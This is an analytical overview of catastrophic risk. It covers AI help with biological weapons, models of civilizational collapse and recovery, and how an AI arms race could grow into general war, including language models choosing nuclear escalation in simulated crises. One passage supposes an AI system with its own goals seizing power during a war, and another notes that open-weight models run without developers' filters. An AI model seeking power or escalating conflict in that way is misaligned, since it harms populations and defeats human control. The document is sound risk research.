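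### How much AI helps small groups now

The number of dangerous actors depends on how many people could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Early tests suggested that this number might be large. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), although answering questions is different from doing laboratory work.

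Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with little experience do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models, with safety filters off, as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

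Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect, even one that more than doubled the success rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of their assistants fell during the trial.

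AI helped novices far more at the computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so part of the novices' difficulty was knowing what to ask. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 a lack of practical skill still held novices back more than a lack of knowledge did. Forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

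The models in these studies are now well out of date, and developers' own judgements have become more worrying. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk, the first of its products to receive that rating. "High" means the product could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI chose the rating without definitive evidence that the product could do this.

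Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with "some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had already called the CB-2 judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The argument about extinction mostly concerns CB-2, since a known weapon is less likely than a new one to kill everyone.

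*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of its newest model, released in November. Teams used the model to plan difficult scientific projects, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The model still overestimated how novel its ideas were and showed poor judgement about which details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump.

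The verdict also depends on what Anthropic chooses to test. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on the model's failures of strategic judgement and expert-level thinking in exercises with people. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic has narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to whether a model can replace scarce experts. A model that made such weapons easier to develop in some other way might not count.

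Trained scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Such research may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. But trained scientists already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, and modest help could take them much further.

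Developers rely on safeguards to keep this help from the wrong people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards can lapse, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a lapse that lasted 11 months. A company can also filter only the models it runs itself, so people who download an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. If open-weight models are as far behind in biology as they are in computer security, one as capable as Mythos 5.1 could be available to anyone by the spring of 2027. Anthropic's assessment is that such a model could help people with basic training make known weapons but could not replace the experts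 needed to make a new one.

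## The case that a survivable collapse still endangers the long-term future

A nuclear war or a germ made from a known recipe would probably leave many people alive, and William MacAskill expects the survivors' descendants to rebuild. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of humanity and left about 8 million people, he puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%. In December 2025 he argued that, even if the survivors do recover, it can be wrong to assume, as people usually do, that such a catastrophe matters far less for the distant future than extinction. If it strikes after people have safely developed superintelligence, their descendants will have to develop it again, and the second attempt could fail.

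MacAskill describes several ways to lose that much technology. An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or an AI takeover that people defeat but that destroys their power grids could do it. More slowly, a ban on advanced AI combined with falling birth rates could leave too few people to make advanced chips. One commenter doubted this last route because groups with many children would gradually replace those with few. Climate change probably matters less here. Another commenter thought superintelligence would almost certainly solve it, so climate disasters would mostly come before the first attempt and would not force a second one.

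This argument assumes that superintelligence does not quickly make the world safe. MacAskill thinks it might not, because several rivals could have it and cheap new weapons could be developed years before the defences against them. The danger would therefore be greatest in a world where AI is widely held.

### The arithmetic of a second attempt

Call one passage through the time of perils a run. The first run ends in existential catastrophe with probability *p*. If it doesn't, a catastrophic setback follows with probability *q*, and the second run then ends in existential catastrophe with probability *p*₂. For humanity to fail on the second run, it has to survive the first, suffer the setback and then fail, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*₂. The total risk is therefore

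*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*₂.

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. For *p*, MacAskill uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that existential risk over the next hundred years is about one in six, or 17%. If *q* is 10% and the second run is as dangerous as the first, the Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4%. Total risk rises from 17% to 18.4%.

That correction is small overall but can be large for a particular danger. Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from nuclear war is about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after superintelligence, and a 10% existential risk in the second run. The indirect risk is then 0.5%, five times the direct risk, and the total is 0.6%.

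This result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a setback from war, for which MacAskill gives no evidence. At 5%, a war that causes a setback is 50 times as likely as one that ends humanity directly. If a tenth of second runs fail, the indirect risk exceeds the direct risk whenever that ratio is above ten. The ratio is much lower for engineered pandemics, to which Ord assigns a direct risk of about 3.3%. A 10% chance of a setback from a pandemic would add about one percentage point of indirect risk.

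People could also suffer more than one setback. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, counted from the start of a run. The run can end in catastrophe, with probability *p*. It can end in lasting safety, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Or it can end in a setback, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, which returns people to the start, where the eventual risk is again *E*. So

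*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*,

and collecting the terms in *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

The expected number of runs is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*), by the same reasoning. With *p* at 17%, the two formulas give:

| Chance of a setback (*q*) | Total risk, one setback at most | Total risk, any number of setbacks | Expected runs, any number of setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
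| 25% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

Repetition hardly matters until setbacks are likely. As *q* approaches 100%, though, eventual catastrophe becomes almost certain even if each run is fairly safe.

The second formula can also be used to compare making a run safer with preventing setbacks. If *p* and *q* are both 10%, taking one percentage point off *p* lowers *E* ten times as much as taking one point off *q*, because *p* applies to every run and *q* only creates extra ones. With *p* still at 10%, a point off *q* would lower *E* more than a point off *p* only if *q* were above 91%. Even with both at 10%, preventing setbacks could be the better use of money if a point off *q* cost less than a tenth as much as a point off *p*.

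### Whether one success predicts another

MacAskill's main examples assume that the second run is about as dangerous as the first. A commenter on his essay objected that this depends on the kind of risk. A fair coin that has landed heads once may well land tails next time. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, one toss shows how every later toss will land. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could be like the second coin. Perhaps the available methods either work or don't, and people who had built a safe superintelligence once would know that it could be done.

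Most cases fall somewhere in between, and a short calculation shows how much the objection matters. If the true risk per run is *r*, people survive the first run with probability 1 − *r* and then fail the second with probability *r*. Averaging over what *r* might be, and counting only the cases in which people survived the first run, gives

*p*₂ = *p* − *V* / (1 − *p*),

where *V* is the variance of *r*, a measure of how widely the possible values spread around their average.

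Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10%. If the outcome is pure chance, *V* is zero and the second run also has a 10% risk. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, but surviving once lowers the estimate for the second run to 9.1%. If the true risk has a nine-in-ten chance of being 1% and a one-in-ten chance of being 91%, the estimate drops to 1.9%. The dispute about alignment looks more like the last case, since some experts expect little trouble and others near-certain disaster. A comment on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* raises a similar problem with Ord's figures. They already include uncertainty about the true rate, so compounding them over time overstates the danger to people who have survived so far.

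MacAskill agreed that the risk from misaligned AI should be lower in the second run than in the first, but pointed out that the same reasoning reduces the value of alignment work today. Such work changes little if AI is bound to be safe or bound to be fatal. He also thought biological risk seems to depend more on chance, which makes it comparatively more important. This is a good argument about what to work on, but it does not restore the Sisyphus risk to its original size. Another commenter added that if AI were reliably safe, people would have more reason to worry about the other ways of losing a good future.

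MacAskill also has reason to think a second run could be more dangerous. He believes present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so a society that started over would probably do worse. He also expects most knowledge of alignment to disappear in a collapse. If the risk is 5% now and would be 20% in a second run, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points, or 40% of the original risk. His estimate for the second run depends on whether present society's prospects come from good institutions, which a collapse could destroy, or from facts about AI, which would still hold afterwards.

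### How far back people would have to go

Two commenters questioned the hundred-year threshold for a catastrophic setback. One thought that losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the time of perils, and that disasters of this size are more likely. The other noted that the threshold can also count setbacks that would not force a repeat. If people had lived with aligned superintelligence for two centuries, they could lose a hundred years of technology and still have aligned superintelligence. This commenter proposed testing instead whether the catastrophe destroys every aligned superintelligence.

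The essay was also unclear about when the first run ends. It placed the end at "robust existential security", such as stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global government. A commenter objected that a world with both would be much less exposed to setbacks than one that had only built capable AI. MacAskill accepted the correction and said the run should end once people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, which he expects before good global government. He added that alignment isn't really all or nothing, and that a catastrophe halfway through solving it would also be a serious loss.

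The long-term loss from a setback depends on when it happens. If people have already passed safely through the dangerous period, a setback exposes them to a new risk of *p*₂, so the loss is *p*₂ times the loss from extinction, or about a sixth of it using Ord's figure. If the setback comes before superintelligence, people have not yet faced that danger, so under MacAskill's formula, there is no loss unless the later attempt is riskier than the one it replaced.

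### Models in which each attempt can be harder

An earlier group of models covers collapses before superintelligence and lets the odds change from one attempt to the next. The simplest is the cyclical model in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Arepo (2023). It is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Civilization can be preindustrial, industrial, in a time of perils, spread over several planets or similarly isolated settlements, interstellar (which Arepo treats as permanently safe), or extinct.

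The original version gave every time of perils the same odds. In the revision, Arepo separated the current one, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945, from all later ones. After a collapse, people would have to get through their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis to return to today's position. They would have little or no fossil fuel, but at least one earlier disaster to learn from.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* turns these ideas into calculators. Arepo's sample inputs to the simpler one, loosely based on public forecasts, give these results:

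| State of civilization | Chance of becoming interstellar | Long-term cost of moving there from today, relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Today's time of perils | 52% | None |
| Later time of perils | 28% | 47% |
| Industrial | 27% | 48% |
| Preindustrial | 23% | 56% |
| Several planets | 78% | A gain of 50% |

On these numbers, a collapse is about half as bad as extinction, and roughly three times as bad as in MacAskill's example. Arepo warns against taking the numbers too seriously, and other people who entered their own guesses got very different results. Part of the difference from MacAskill's example comes from how Arepo defines success. By this definition, a civilization that lived well on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never reached another star would be a failure, though few people would call its first million years an existential catastrophe.

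Arepo's decay model adds a count of past collapses, so each one can lower the odds that the next attempt succeeds. The odds fall mainly because every civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. If they fall quickly, humanity has only a few attempts, and saving resources for later civilizations may matter more than helping survivors recover fast. A nuclear war that destroyed those resources would then be worse than a pandemic that left them in place. If the odds fall slowly and humanity might need hundreds of attempts, a small but lasting harm, such as a build-up of toxic metals, could add up to a large loss.

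A later essay, *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, reduces the decay model to one line. Let *r* be the annual risk of collapse, *N* the number of years needed to get through the time of perils, and *f* the "friction", the factor by which each collapse lengthens the next attempt. The *k*th civilization succeeds with probability

(1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1)).

Take an annual risk of 0.1% and a passage of 120 years. Since 80 of those years have gone by, the present civilization has a 96% chance of getting through the rest. Later civilizations would face the full period:

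| Friction (*f*) | Second civilization succeeds | Third civilization succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 1.4 | 84% | 79% |
| 4 | 62% | 15% |
| 16 | 15% | Practically zero |

With a friction of 1, a second attempt is no slower than the first, and the drop from 96% to 89% comes only from having to repeat the 80 years since 1945. Any larger drop comes from higher friction. At a friction of 16, *Fruit picking as an existential risk* rates a collapse as about 84% as bad as extinction, but it says that friction is extremely hard to estimate, even to within a factor of ten.

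This measure compares one attempt with the next and leaves out later attempts. With a friction of 1.4, the second, third and fourth civilizations would fail about 16%, 21% and 29% of the time. All three would fail in only about 1% of cases, so if people always survived and recovered, a collapse would do very little long-term harm. With a friction of 16, further attempts would hardly help, because the third would take about 30,000 years. So the argument that collapse is nearly as bad as extinction holds only if friction is high, the annual risk is high, or there is a substantial chance that one of the collapses is final.

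The essay's most pessimistic annual risk is 1.6%. This figure combines President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in war with two occasions when a Soviet officer's refusal may have prevented a nuclear launch. Arepo's assumptions about these cases imply only a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war since 1945. At 1.6% a year, a second civilization would have a 6% chance of success even with a friction of 1.4, compared with about 52% for the present one. The calculation assumes that each refusal prevented a war that would have destroyed civilization, but nobody knows whether a single launch would have led to such a war.

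Arepo's perils-focused model estimates the harm from the ten-year setbacks that MacAskill's commenter had in mind. It divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, and a recession or a limited war can set civilization back a few years. Suppose the annual risk of collapse is 0.2%. A depression that erases ten years of progress then adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapsing before reaching safety. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers it by about 0.4%. This loss is tiny compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are far more common.

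AI could make much of this modelling irrelevant. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* concedes that its argument fails if superintelligence arrives within about a decade, kills everyone if it goes wrong and solves every other problem if it goes right. As of late 2026, the first condition looks much more plausible than the passage of 120 years or more that the essay describes. The other two are less certain, and MacAskill disputes them when he describes a world that has aligned superintelligence and still fights wars.

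In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated collapse and recovery over a thousand years and also found that resources matter a great deal. In their simulation, technology grows until resources run out or a random shock hits. Civilization then lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Across ten imagined futures, civilization was active between 38% and 100% of the time. How fast people used up resources and what fraction they regained after a collapse consistently had the largest effects. In "Wild West", a future with a fragmented and competitive society, the first stock of resources would last about 467 years if no shock came first, and each later stock only about 47.

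Each restart in the simulation restores the same fraction, so later restarts are no worse than the first, unlike in Arepo's decay model. Civilization also always recovers, so the simulation cannot show how likely a collapse is to be final. Blanco and colleagues chose most of the parameters to fit the stories of the ten futures, without measuring them in real societies.

### A modest argument for concentrated power

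MacAskill sees the Sisyphus risk as a modest argument against a strongly diffuse AI world. In such a world, more parties could start a great war or an arms race in biological weapons, so *q* would be higher. Fewer parties could cause a setback if one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and most of the world's military force. MacAskill grants, however, that a malevolent or incompetent holder of such power could lock in something terrible.

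A rough calculation shows why he calls it modest. Suppose concentration cut *q* from 20% to 5%, with *p* and *p*₂ both at 17%. Total risk would fall by 0.83 × 0.15 × 0.17, or about two percentage points. If surviving once is good evidence that people could do so again, and *p*₂ is only 1.9%, the gain shrinks to about a quarter of a point. If *p*₂ is 77%, the chance of failure for a preindustrial society in Arepo's sample, the gain is nearly ten points. That is still well below the 25 points of tyranny risk from a world government, based on Caplan's guesses. If a thousand-year tyranny were as bad as extinction, the Sisyphus risk alone would not justify a world government on these figures, though a trusted coalition might be much less dangerous.

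A setback would also expose civilization to the risk of tyranny again. This is a further loss for people in a free society, since their descendants could fall under a tyranny that they had avoided. But for people already living under an AI-backed tyranny, a collapse could be a way out. These effects would roughly cancel if free and tyrannical societies were equally likely to suffer setbacks. MacAskill thinks a society that suffers a setback after superintelligence is more likely to have been liberal than authoritarian, which would make setbacks worse on balance. He also suspects that the survivors' descendants would have worse values, though he admits that the case for this is not very strong.

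Some commenters questioned whether concentration would lower *q* at all. Rulers may treat their subjects better when they fear foreign enemies, so a world government, which would have none, could exploit people more and provoke more unrest. Competing AI systems may value humans as allies, while a single dominant system would lack that reason to keep them on its side. Rivals might still strike first to stop a takeover even if they believed the winner's AI would be benign, because their leaders would not want to give up power.

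Nobody has good data on which effect is larger. Blanco and colleagues assume that their centralized authoritarian future has a 0.3% annual chance of collapse from an outside shock, three times the chance they assume for their fragmented "Wild West" future. MacAskill expects the opposite pattern.

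## How a conflict among AI-armed powers could grow

Whether a world of widely held AI would suffer more setbacks than one of concentrated AI depends on how its rivalries turn into wars and how large those wars become. An AI race could lead to a general war in several ways, which would probably overlap in a real crisis.

### Routes from rivalry to general war

The most direct route is a preventive attack on a rival's AI project, as in OscarD's example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then, if these fail, by attacking power plants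 or bombing data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The paper also suggests building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that sabotage doesn't grow into a wider war.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a government has to act earlier, based on what its spies believe is happening inside a rival's laboratory. If it acts too soon, it has attacked a nuclear power over an ordinary training run, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have a system that can defend itself. The rival can also copy its models to hidden sites, in which case only a much larger attack would work.

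AI could also threaten a country's nuclear forces. A nuclear power deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. AI that searched satellite images and sonar recordings might find its submarines and mobile launchers, and better missile defences might stop most of the missiles that survived the strike. A government that expected to lose its weapons would have a reason to use them early or let local commanders launch them, even if it was wrong about what its rival could do. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, think that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces has much more potential to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of lethal drones. Drone swarms are still too costly and hard to produce in bulk to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

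Leaders already have very little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. AI could give leaders more time by analysing warnings faster, but it could also speed up attacks. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. But a president with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation can hardly question it.

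AI systems may also be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An officer today might check an alarm against several AI systems. If they shared training data or an underlying model, they could all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

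A war would also give an AI system with its own goals a better chance to seize power. Armies would connect AI to weapons and networks quickly, with less testing, and could not easily switch it off while the enemy kept using its own. Even a failed takeover could enlarge the war. The government using the system might have to shut down the networks that ran its power grid and air defences, just when the enemy was most likely to take advantage. If the system had fired missiles, the enemy would probably blame the government, which would struggle to prove that it had lost control. This scenario is hypothetical, and no past war closely resembles it.

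A crisis could combine several of these routes. For example, one state's hackers might damage a rival's data centre, and the rival might respond with a cyberattack that unintentionally disables part of the first state's early-warning network. The first state would then have minutes to decide how to respond, without knowing whether this was an accident or the start of a nuclear strike.

### What past wars imply about the size of the next

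Most wars stay small. The Correlates of War data set lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

In the mid-twentieth century, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates *α* at 1.53 for wars with at least about 7,000 battle deaths. The chance that a war exceeds a given size then falls in proportion to that size raised to the power −0.53. For a war that has already reached some size, the chance that it goes on to exceed *k* times that size is therefore

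*k*^(−0.53).

| Growth beyond the size already reached | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 69% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 9% |

This is called a heavy tail. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has a 30% chance of killing over 100,000, and a war that has killed a million has the same chance of killing over ten million. By contrast, someone over two metres tall has practically no chance of being over four. With *α* below 2, the mathematical average is also infinite, so the average death toll of past wars is a poor guide to the next one, which could kill more soldiers than all the earlier wars together.

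The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found similar odds in *Only the Dead*. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, and a 1% chance of exceeding every international war of the past two centuries. With 50 wars in a century, a 1% chance in each gives about a 39% chance of at least one such war in that century. Clauset's figure for a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

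*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that the biggest wars grew because the fighting escalated, not because they were unusually long or unusually intense at first. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that annual deaths double and a 1% risk that they rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, perhaps because a single country runs out of recruits and money. Wars between states show no such tendency, though the yearly data cover only 22 of them.

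In the model that best matched the sizes of wars between states, the intensity of fighting could change twice a year, compared with once a year in civil wars. If AI made planning, production and attack faster, intensity might change many more times a year. If each change carried a 1% chance of a tenfold jump, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 5% over five changes and 39% over fifty. Faster fighting would also bring more chances to calm down, so it would widen the range of outcomes without making every war worse.

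Extending the curve far beyond the Second World War is risky. The forum post *How bad could a war get* reports that Braumoeller's estimates give each war a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If wars keep breaking out at the usual rate, there is about an 18% chance of a war twice as bad by 2100, and a 1.2% chance of one that kills eight billion. But the data count deaths in battle, and a war would probably stop before it had killed everyone. Other curves fit the same data about as well or better, and some make enormous wars much rarer. Governments might also be unable to organize a war on that scale, or public pressure might force them to end it. The post accepts these doubts but finds no technological reason for a limit below extinction, because nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons need far fewer soldiers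 per death than older weapons.

### Whether the long peace is more than luck

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the world wars. If the risk of a war that large has really fallen, figures based on two centuries of data are too pessimistic.

Clauset tested this by simulating histories in which the risk never changes. He counted wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths and found ten from 1914 to 1939 and five from 1940 to 2003. In the simulations, 62% of histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Large wars would have to stay this rare for about another hundred years before the pattern could be statistically distinguished from luck.

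*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by Nassim Taleb, reaches a similar conclusion from a much longer record. It puts the average wait for a conflict with at least ten million casualties at 136 years. At that rate, a 70-year gap has about a 60% chance of occurring by luck. Scaling past casualties up to today's population reduces the average wait to 52 years and the chance of such a gap to about 26%.

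Other researchers find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis in which the pattern of battle deaths shifts around 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but an individual's risk of dying in battle has apparently fallen since 1945. Much of this dispute is about whether to divide war deaths by population. Dividing makes sense for measuring one person's risk, but Clauset objects that it assumes wars grow in proportion to population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

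The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Steven Pinker, who made the best-known case that violence has declined, accepts that war sizes have a heavy tail. In a passage quoted in *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, he calls a war that kills 100 million people extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". Clauset says his test can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. A moderate fall in risk since 1945 fits the evidence about as well as no fall. If the long peace did have causes, such as secure nuclear forces, an AI race might weaken them.

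### Language models in simulated crises

No war between AI-armed powers is on record, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another early experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

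In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

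At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Threats of full nuclear attack occurred in 76%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2. No model made even a small concession, whereas the Cuban missile crisis ended when both sides agreed to remove missiles.

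GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, the result is relevant to an AI race, because a government that expects a rival to have superintelligence by next spring also faces a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation in August. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose among no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, and conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear force less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time. All five runs of the same question agreed in only 43% of cases. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time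 when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from the studies' designs. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, a 16-turn game would have about a 48% chance of nuclear use. Payne's games also had winners and losers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a simulated crisis in which AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons once that side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so the results are only tentative evidence that goals matter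 more than any built-in aggression.

The experiment closest to the question of concentrated or diffuse AI is much simpler. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, let models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a peaceful opponent gave the best result, and being attacked while doing nothing gave the worst. War ended 65% of games with two players and 81% with three. In two-player games, the share fell to 42.5% when the players could send each other messages. When they knew which round was the last, every game ended in war.

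Much of the extra danger in games with three players rather than two could come simply from having one more player who can start a war. If each player independently had a 41% chance of attacking at some point, war would break out in 65% of two-player games and 79% of three-player games. The actual attacks were not fully independent, since both sides attacked at once in nearly half of the two-player wars. The messages lowered the risk by more than the third player raised it, so a diffuse world with good communication might be safer than a pair of silent rivals. Chupilkin does not claim that the results carry over to real states.

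Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models and almost none about human leaders. Models learn from strategic writing that is full of threats and resolve but contains little about accepting defeat. Official statements also exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. The language of a prompt can also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues cite a test in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

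The results would matter to governments mainly when they take advice from AI models. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already help shape strategists' discussions. An adviser that readily suggests nuclear threats, and gives a different answer when asked again, could make a crisis worse even if humans make every decision. How much worse is unknown, because the games had no human leaders who could reject the advice. The games also used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

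### How often a catastrophe would become extinction

Even an enormous war can leave survivors. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The participants were experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

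| Cause, by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe, extinction | Implied chance of extinction after a catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe, extinction | Implied chance of extinction after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9%, 1% | 11% | 20%, 6% | 30% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4%, 0.074% | 2% | 8%, 0.55% | 7% |
| AI | 2.1%, 0.38% | 18% | 12%, 3% | 25% |
| Engineered germs | 0.8%, 0.01% | 1% | 3%, 1% | 33% |

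Both groups thought that most catastrophes would leave survivors, whatever the cause, but that a catastrophe caused by AI was much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. This may be because a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, while a hostile AI could keep pursuing the survivors. These comparisons use ratios of two medians, which may not match what any one forecaster believed, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared.

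Forecasts about nuclear war imply a similar chance that an extremely deadly war would cause extinction. *How bad could a war get* cites predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus that a war with at least 1,000 nuclear detonations would have a 45% chance of killing more than four billion people and a 2% chance of causing extinction. This implies that about 4% of wars that kill more than four billion people would kill everyone. Braumoeller's curve gives a 6% chance of extinction for a war that has already become twice as bad as the Second World War. Few people had made the Metaculus forecasts, and the 45% is too high, according to the post. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), did not cover extinction. Its median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and its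 median experienced forecaster gave 1%.

For a war fought only with nuclear weapons, these estimates put the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction at between 2% and 7%. If the war also involved engineered germs, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of more than 25. The two groups remained far apart even though the tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading one another.

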